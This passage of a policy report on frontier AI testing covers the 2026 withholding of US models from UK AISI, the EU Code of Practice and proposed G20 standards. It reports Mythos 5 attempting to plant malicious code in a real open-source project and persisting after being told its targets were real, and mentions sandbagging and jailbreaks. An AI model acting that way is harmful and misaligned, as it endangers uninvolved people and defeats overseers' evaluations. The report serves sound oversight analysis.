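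Both parties have supported the center. The plan to write it into law began with a bipartisan task force in the previous Congress, according to MeriTalk. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to give the center the budget and technical expertise to keep pace with frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They wanted independent government testing alongside tests by qualified outsiders. In November, the center's allocation was still $10 million a year.

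The new Congress may press harder for answers about the missing reports. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes broad plans to investigate AI companies and the government's dealings with them. In August, Democratic members could only write letters, but from January their party will control the committees that can issue subpoenas. Obernolte's bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before then.

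OpenAI has campaigned for the center too. In a policy blueprint published in early June, it called for giving CAISI more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the center could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with leading companies. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that OpenAI had also talked to administration officials about preserving the center's power.

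The company had good commercial reasons for this. It had worked with these testers since 2024, whereas the executive order offered it a classified process under the NSA, whose officials might judge a model dangerous and slow its release. Delay was a real risk, as OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 that summer after discussions with the administration. A respected civilian agency could also give OpenAI's products a kind of approval that the company's own staff can't. As long as testing stays voluntary, OpenAI keeps the final decision on release, so it gives up fairly little by supporting a stronger center.

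More money for the center could still hurt OpenAI, because better-funded testers find more flaws, and some of those flaws would become public if the center resumed its reports. OpenAI has accepted this risk in Britain, where it keeps giving models to UK AISI even though they do badly on some of the institute's tests. Kratsios, Obernolte, Cantwell and Rounds also want a better-funded center, and they don't sell AI models, so OpenAI's interest is a poor reason to refuse the money. Congress would do better to attach a condition that OpenAI may like less, such as a duty to publish at least a summary of each test.

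## The withholding of US models from British testers in 2026

In September 2026, reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute still had its staff, budget and agreements with both companies, so the episode shows fairly clearly what it can do without access to new models.

### Earlier limits on foreign access

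The American government had begun restricting foreign access to frontier models three months earlier. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The government cited national security and disagreed with Anthropic about a possible jailbreak. Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid compliance problems. In a debate four days later, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of the House of Lords said President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes.

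*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic could then release Fable 5 widely, but restored access to Mythos 5 only for a limited group of approved American organisations. UK AISI had tested both models before their release and was running Mythos 5 on its cyber ranges in late July, so it must have kept its access or regained it by then.

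Other restrictions came as requests. In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and another White House office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. In July, CNBC reported that the government was also deciding who could join the programmes through which Anthropic and OpenAI share their strongest cyber models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed.

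In August, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account by Minval Politika.

### The Mythos 5.1 refusal

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is generally available. Mythos 5.1 has safeguards designed to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and only organisations in Anthropic's trusted access programs can use it. At first, all of these organisations were American. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

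About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests of one of its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. An unnamed source in the British government told the Financial Times that national security officials feared the start of a trend. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but they couldn't confirm it.

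Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the lack of access on the record in a September letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne (2026) had already complained on 7 September, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that the institute took almost two months to respond to a request to meet his committee and then proposed a date when members were unavailable.

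De Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. According to Mint, he added that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". This was a fair point about Astra, but testing it didn't make up for the lack of access to Mythos 5.1, because each company trains its models differently and a test of one company's safeguards can't reveal the weaknesses in another's.

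Other evidence supports de Zoete's statement that Britain was not the only country left out. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks but still didn't have Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

Anthropic gave no public reason for the refusal, and Bloomberg reported that the company gave the institute none either. Anthropic still seems open to some outside scrutiny. On 9 September, it promised "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

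### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to CNA, Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House didn't reply (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

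The request probably happened, since officials on both sides described it, but its date and exact scope are much less certain. ITPro connected it with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released on 22 September. But the public could already use these models by the time of Politico's report, so the request would have mattered more for later models and for special versions with weaker safeguards.

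The American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before it let the companies share models with partners. This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can do the most harm before anyone has fixed them. But this is a better reason to limit the number of users than to exclude a small team of testers in an allied government. British organisations use much of the same software as American ones and also need time to fix it.

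The official also said that the developers were "American companies" and that a US review first had been the policy for every new frontier model. This is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release, unless American agencies had already finished their own review. If they had, the policy would only mean that British testers had to test after American agencies. Yet American organisations had been using Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when Politico published its story. Either the US government's review continued long after the release, or the White House wanted more than to review models first.

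It is also uncertain whether the request caused the Mythos 5.1 refusal. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have followed it, although LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later presented the connection as fact. Anthropic's announcement shows it was discussing access with the government, so American officials were probably involved, but they may have approved a list that Anthropic drew up or asked for a shorter one.

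The report came at an awkward time for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. Two days earlier, he had met President Trump in New York, where he was promoting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and UK AISI as a leading AI safety institution. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. The British government avoided criticising the White House or the companies, and said the institute continued to work closely with both.

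### The reversal in October

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in a speech that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models the institute was testing. The Indian Express points out that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

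Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days. They count from Politico's report of the request to the Telegraph's report of its reversal, so the restriction may have lasted longer. Narayan's speech came 41 days after the release of Mythos 5.1.

Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence that the restriction had ended, because the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models, with no mention of Google. The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra is much stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave the institute that model before release.

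Anthropic's record is less clear. In October it published research on the July incident alongside UK AISI, but this concerned the older Mythos 5. On 9 November it launched Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that Anthropic said it had tested the underlying model extensively before release, but does not mention UK AISI.

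No public statement appears to show that the institute received Mythos 5.1. The government rarely discusses which models it has, so the institute may have received it privately. When an MP asked whether several companies had given the institute their latest models, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing. Ministers and officials have said more when the answer was favourable, as with Astra in September and Argon in October.

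### Whose consent the institute needs

The episode shows that UK AISI needs the consent of the US government as well as that of the American laboratories, which had seemed to be enough. After the October reversal, American companies could share models with Britain without angering the White House, but they had no new duty to do so.

The companies' consent also depends on the government's. As far as anyone has reported, the September request had no legal force, so OpenAI and Anthropic could have declined it. But Anthropic had learned in June how quickly the government could shut down access to its products. RUSI argues that the June order was a reminder that the state can command what companies offer voluntarily. It also thinks a company that the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk, as Anthropic had been, would have little leverage to refuse. Anthropic was also preparing to sell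 shares to the public, which would have made another suspension especially costly.

The companies still had some influence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google submitted joint comments on a draft of the US testing framework, and the White House accepted their argument that the framework shouldn't interfere with A/B tests during development (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Any similar effort they made to protect British access was private.

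Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected the problem to get worse. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The reversal a month later suggests that Washington is more flexible than he feared, but a single reversal is weak evidence about the next two years. Narayan didn't promise that the access would last, and said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

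Restricting the institute could also make Americans less safe. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 refusal a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI had more overall capacity than its US counterpart. If American testers miss a flaw that British testers would have found, American users are exposed to it too.

### What the institute could do without the newest models

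Much of the institute's work could continue. It could still test open-weight models such as Kimi K3. Inspect and its other software didn't depend on the White House, and neither did its advice to developers, which it published on 12 October. It could also use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, although the model's safeguards would have interfered with tests of hacking and biology.

Even with access, the institute might have been unable to run its full set of cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 for much of September because of the pause after the July incident. The practical loss may therefore have been smaller than the dates alone suggest.

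Older models were useful for studying behaviour. On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic published their findings on Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project. When Anthropic replayed the test from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. Kumari reports that UK AISI found Mythos 5 kept going even after it repeatedly received information that its targets were real people unrelated to the test, and that it often acknowledged the harm this could do.

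These results make one innocent explanation of the July incident less plausible. If the model had only mistaken real people for part of a simulation, telling it the truth should have stopped it. But the institute also found that the model often justified its actions by treating real targets as simulated, so it may not have believed what it was told. The replays started from one point in one transcript, so the 83% figure is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would attack in general.

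Some of this work probably took place during the restriction. If so, Anthropic was cooperating on a difficult investigation of an old model while the institute had no access to the new one. That would fit better with political pressure than with a loss of trust in the British testers.

The gap most hurt the institute's ability to warn people quickly. In April, it had published its findings on the first Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it, according to the New York Times report carried by The Star in Malaysia. Ministers cited the tests almost immediately in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which warned business leaders that AI could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. In September, ministers had no British test of Mythos 5.1 on which to base such a warning, and would have had to rely on what Anthropic published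 or what American agencies chose to tell them. Testing an older model couldn't solve this, because the warning would need to cover what the new one could do.

### What restored access

The institute's expertise may have made British access seem more worthwhile to both governments, but it can't explain why the White House changed its mind in October, because the staff were just as expert in September. The laboratories' wishes are also unlikely to explain the change on their own, since both companies had worked with the institute for years before the restriction and neither is known to have campaigned against it.

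Diplomacy is a better explanation. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping ministers and technology executives to talk, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. His account naturally favours British diplomacy. Because executives were also present, the laboratories might have helped to persuade the White House.

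American policy was changing for other reasons too. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Growing worry about such incidents may have made the White House more willing to accept British help. British lobbying probably contributed, but it is hard to know whether it would have worked a month earlier.

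### Proposals for statutory access

Before the Mythos 5.1 refusal, people had already called for the institute to have legal powers. In the Lords debate in June, one member said UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that might yield instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The member wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models but said existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks in their own sectors.

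The refusal gave campaigners another argument for mandatory testing. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and he wanted governments to require independent safety testing. In a letter of 4 September, Parliament's science committee had also asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The committee was responding to the Hugging Face attack, before the refusal had been reported.

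The government had resisted such proposals before. In July 2025, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, was asked whether ministers would give UK AISI statutory powers and answered that most AI systems should be regulated when people use them. That October, Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a question about mandatory pre-deployment tests by describing the institute's voluntary work with developers. In January 2026, a speaker in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) complained that the government had stalled on its promise of binding rules for the most powerful models.

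A statute would help most when a company is slow or reluctant to share a model, and much less when the American government objects. It could set a deadline for sharing, which the voluntary agreements never did, and apply it equally to every company selling in Britain.

The simplest law, making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, would not have required Anthropic to show Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, because the company was offering it only to American organisations. Parliament could go further and demand access to every frontier model made by a company that does business in Britain. But if the US government issued another order like the one in June, the company would have to break British or American law, and an American company would almost certainly obey the US government. Britain could fine it or ban its products, but a ban would deprive British customers of useful models and still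 not give the institute the one it wanted to test.

A statute might have been more useful in September, when Washington apparently made only a request, because a company could have replied that British law required it to share the model. RUSI makes a similar argument for shared access standards, which it thinks would give laboratories more political weight to resist government pressure. Helping companies resist such requests is probably the best argument for a British access power, but it fails once the American government turns its request into an order.

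Narayan wants Britain to depend less on foreign companies by developing more of its own technology. UK AISI could test a British model more easily, but doing so wouldn't reveal the flaws in Mythos. The government's wider strategy is to develop technology that other countries need, especially AI hardware, for which it has a £1.1 billion plan. This could eventually give Britain something to bargain with, but it is a slow way to obtain a model for testing.

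### Work that needs no privileged access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in November, suggest that UK AISI rely less on early access to models and help build a British industry of companies that test AI systems. The institute would maintain Inspect as shared infrastructure and help set requirements for testing AI in settings such as critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify companies that meet those requirements, which would help them win government and private contracts.

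They also propose more research, in partnership with the British research agency ARIA, on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They think the institute is well placed for this because it has strong technical staff and belongs to neither AI superpower. They warn against overstretching those staff, and ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate for the industry role.

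This is a sensible precaution, since the institute could continue most of this work if Washington cut off access again. Its record also suggests that outsiders will use its methods without being told to. But privileged access led to some of its most valuable results, including finding flaws in biological safeguards before attackers could use them. Testing new models also helps staff learn which methods no longer work. An institute that gave up early access could still influence how others test AI, but it would have far fewer chances to get a dangerous flaw fixed before release.

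## Testing practice in law and in proposed international standards

The British and American institutes can't make their methods compulsory, but legislators can write them into law. The European Union has gone furthest in regulating how companies test frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have passed lighter laws, and the British government hopes to spread its approach through an agreement among the G20 countries.

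### The Commission's powers and the shortage of experts

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe, with extra duties for the most advanced models. The European Commission enforces the Act through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model and have a model recalled, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine the company. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

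A company that wants European customers therefore can't turn the Commission away as easily as Anthropic turned away UK AISI in September. But the law didn't automatically give European government testers the newest American model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, still lacked Mythos 5.1 more than a month after the Commission's powers took effect. This is weak evidence about how well the powers work, because ENISA was negotiating for access, not enforcing the Act. At the start of December 2026, the powers were four months old, too new to judge by results.

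Regulators' powers are also of little use without staff who can run tests. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on frontier models raised this problem in a July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

They recommended that the Commission learn from UK AISI, which "does not even have regulation to enforce". They praised its higher pay, its faster hiring and its in-house headhunters, who travelled to California to meet candidates. They warned that if the Commission kept its usual procedures, many of the best people would join bodies like UK AISI instead.

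This is clear, documented British influence on advice to the EU, though the advice is about hiring testers, not how to test. It also shows the drafters didn't think legal powers could make up for a lack of expertise.

### What the Code of Practice requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way for companies to comply with the Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The European Commission says the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The drafters assumed there would be between five and 15 such companies.

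When eliciting a model's capabilities, companies must use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" to avoid underestimating them. They must try at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model, and give it the tools it would have in ordinary use. A company testing for the risk of an attack by a well-funded criminal group, for example, can't rely on one attempt with a basic prompt. Companies must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly because it has detected that it is being tested.

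Companies must also have qualified outsiders test the model. These evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. The company must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity and its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and should include the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators should also get relevant information about training data and earlier test results, enough computing power, and enough time, for example at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

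Under one of the two exemptions, a company can skip outside testing if its model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. The new model can't score meaningfully higher on relevant benchmarks or create a materially different danger, so a company would struggle to use this exemption for a new flagship model.

The second exemption applies if the company searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days would count as a search. The company must then explain to the AI Office why it couldn't appoint one, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is easier to abuse than the first, because the company judges who is qualified.

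Outside scrutiny continues after release, when companies must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

The AI Office receives a report on each model that includes the test results, an account of how testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A company can withhold parts of it only if national security law requires it to. This exception could become important for American companies if the US government classifies more of what it learns about their models. The public may see only a summary of the report.

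### How closely the Code matches the institutes' methods

The institutes were already doing much of this before the Commission published the final Code in July 2025. The AI Security Institute began its tests in November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| Subject | Code of Practice, July 2025 | Earlier institute practice |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Access to the version with the fewest safeguards | UK AISI asked for a "helpful-only" version |
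| Elicitation | Tools, prompts, computing power and fine-tuning | Joint UK–US tests used tools and tuned prompts; UK AISI asked to fine-tune models |
| Faults in a test | Time and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that lower scores | UK and US testers read practice attempts and repaired faulty tools |
| Safeguards | Tests under attack, including jailbreaks | UK and US testers attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards |
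| Company information | Relevant training data and past results | UK AISI asked for internal results and talks with the company's testers |
| Privacy of tests | No storing or analysing evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission | Laboratories agreed to keep no logs of UK AISI's tests |
| Time | For example, at least 20 business days | One to two weeks for a standard UK test, several weeks for the most thorough |

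The match on privacy is the most suggestive, because the shared approach is a fairly specific answer to a problem that UK AISI had negotiated over with the laboratories in 2023. The institute's early plans also covered much the same dangers that the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control.

But the clauses on elicitation and outside testing don't credit any institute. The drafters took comments from companies, civil society and independent experts over nine months, and any of them could have suggested the same things. Laboratories were running their own tests long before the Code, and UK AISI had borrowed tasks from METR. The timing shows only that the institutes could have been the source, and to show that a clause came from one, we would need a drafter's account or a submission that the drafters followed.

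The text does mention outside bodies elsewhere. When companies list the risks a model might pose, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel, or other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for the purpose, "such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes" (a name the network dropped five months later). This gives the institutes a small documented role in the EU's system. It covers which risks to consider but not how to test for them, and it depends on the AI Office's endorsement.

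The Code is more demanding than the institutes' agreements in some ways. The joint UK–US tests had only "a limited period" of access, and the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US center in 2024 didn't provide for publication. The Code suggests how long access should last and limits how long a company can delay publication of a finding. The drafters may have borrowed from the institutes, but they also tried to fix weaknesses in the voluntary arrangements.

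However, they didn't reserve the testing for governments. According to the AI news site The Decoder, the first draft would have had companies ensure independent testing before release, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". In the final version, the clause on outside evaluators mentions the AI Office only as a possible source of help for smaller companies, not as a tester. A government institute might still qualify, but the company chooses the evaluator.

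Anthropic, for example, offered the same model as Mythos 5.1 to the public under the name Fable 5.1. A company that followed the Code and sold such a model in Europe would normally have to let outsiders test a version with few safeguards. But it could choose a private American firm as the tester, which would leave UK AISI with nothing to test. The EU's rules therefore provide for independent testing but give the institutes no right to do it.

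### The Code as a yardstick

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested soon after the chapter was published that it might indicate which practices will shape expectations worldwide. In an early sign of this, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight laboratories' practice with the Code's rule on outside evaluators. Three of the eight are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

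A companion page, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), does the same for elicitation. It records, for example, reports of flexible token limits in hacking tests and of results from five attempts in weapons tests. These comparisons show that campaigners treat the Code as a standard. But developers were already varying token limits and counting repeated attempts, so the comparisons aren't evidence that the Code led any laboratory to change its tests.

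METR has also turned the Code into a template for companies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written from the point of view of an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the Code, and to a lesser extent on California's law and common features of existing company policies. A company that used it would adopt rules that EU-appointed experts drafted and a private evaluator adapted, with no institute directly involved.

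The Code's definitions give the laboratories some influence over what it requires. A measure can count as appropriate if it follows best practice, which the Code defines as what the providers of these models accept as best. An institute that wants to raise the standard can therefore either persuade the laboratories to accept a better method or develop one good enough to change the state of the art.

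### American state laws and private auditors

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, leaves more to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims. The report traces this approach to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, not to a testing institute, and describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53.

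An institute's method could still enter this system through a company's published framework. If a company wrote there that it tests on private tasks or tries each attack ten times, officials could check whether it had done so. But each company would choose its own method, and a competitor could choose an easier one.

Ziosi and colleagues say that California still has to decide which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be, and needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. They see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. This is a good reason not to fix one test in a statute, because tests go out of date quickly, as UK AISI found with Zero Energy. But such a law works only if somebody can tell good evidence from bad, which requires the expertise the institutes have built up.

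Individual people link Europe and California more clearly than the institutes do. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU Code before she helped write the California report. Another of the report's writers now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. A third has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show how few people write the rules, apply them and work for the companies the rules cover, though they don't discredit the advice.

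Private auditors may end up doing much of the checking. In early December, the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aimed to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired by a company can have employee-like access and work all year, which a government institute testing dozens of models can't easily match, but the auditor also depends on the company for its fee.

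Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders in September that voluntary scrutiny reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They wanted the government to set binding standards, independent audits to be mandatory, and states to remain free to exceed the federal minimum.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a partly similar proposal on 30 November. The Greek technology publication InfoCom reports that he wants government agencies or licensed private firms to carry out mandatory tests. Licensing would let the government judge an auditor's competence, which a company might otherwise overlook if the auditor was cheap or lenient. An institute could help set the licensing test without examining every model itself.

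Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using an advanced new model to improve future ones, but Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, which shows the limits of what a company will do alone. He has an obvious commercial interest in making competitors wait too, but the risk of falling behind them is also a decent argument for a law. Discussing Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model, he said that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*).

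### The letter to the prime minister

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and its government has relied more on persuasion. On 29 November 2026, UK AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about their concerns (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham cited the letter the next day before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and the government published it that afternoon.

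The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's main claims. The institute said that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". It believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

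The claim about safety techniques is the easiest to defend, because UK AISI had repeatedly found ways around the safeguards of existing models and nobody can yet test the systems it was worried about. The forecast is harder to assess. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* links the prime minister's warning to the institute's estimates of how quickly models are getting better at hacking. Those estimates are evidence of fast progress, but a model can become much better at hacking without being able to run an AI company's research.

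The laboratories' leaders voiced related worries. Hours after Amodei published his proposals, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding. The laboratories' leaders can see research that the institute can't, so their agreement is some evidence. But it isn't fully independent confirmation, because the institute depends on the same companies for models and has hired some of its leaders from them. Burnham had also spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, the day before the letter's date.

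The letter prompted the prime minister to announce a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair himself. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Budget had committed another £500 million to frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The release doesn't give the institute's share.

The binding measures the prime minister described apply mostly to potential victims of AI. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to meet tougher rules and report serious attacks within 24 hours. AI companies were asked to be transparent and offered independent evaluation by UK AISI. The institute helped put AI on the prime minister's agenda, but he didn't propose making its tests compulsory.

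### The G20 proposal

Burnham had told the United Nations in September that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reports. After the letter, he proposed four guardrails for an agreement he called the Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
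- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for uses such as medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

The guardrail on independent experts is closest to the institutes' work, but it doesn't specify who chooses the experts, which version of a model they see, how long they have or whether they can publish. A company could accept this British principle and still give a friendly auditor only two days with the public version of its model. The EU Code addresses all four points, though some only loosely.

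10 Downing Street promised that, before the next G20 meeting in Miami, UK AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion. It had not done so by the start of December. The institute can draw on the general advice that the international network has already agreed, but the network doesn't include China, a G20 member whose companies make some of the most capable open-weight models.

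President Donald Trump is the most obvious obstacle to a G20 agreement. He dismissed worldwide regulation of AI in September. InfoCom reports that he has also warned that strict rules could slow American progress, and has argued for lighter ones because China might catch up. G20 leaders work by consensus, so he could block an agreement or insist on weak wording. A compact without the United States would leave out the government with the most power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

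His concern about competition has some merit, since a rule that only American companies follow would help their rivals. But it is a better argument against one-sided rules than against a shared testing standard. A standard that only made results comparable would take a company little time, and governments could apply it to Chinese open-weight models without the developers' help. A duty to wait for the results would put companies at a disadvantage, but the four guardrails don't include one.

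Timing is another problem, because the G20 leaders' summit under the British presidency isn't until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long. Models also improve so quickly that standards governments draft now would need regular revision. The Code's drafters recommended revising it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

Others think Britain should rely less on agreement. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that laboratories are unlikely to open up voluntarily and that Britain "shouldn't need their permission". He would consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. The EU has shown that a government can impose testing duties on companies that sell in its market without waiting for a global agreement. Britain is a smaller market, so a company could leave it more easily, but Britain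 could reduce that risk by accepting the report that the company already prepares for the AI Office.
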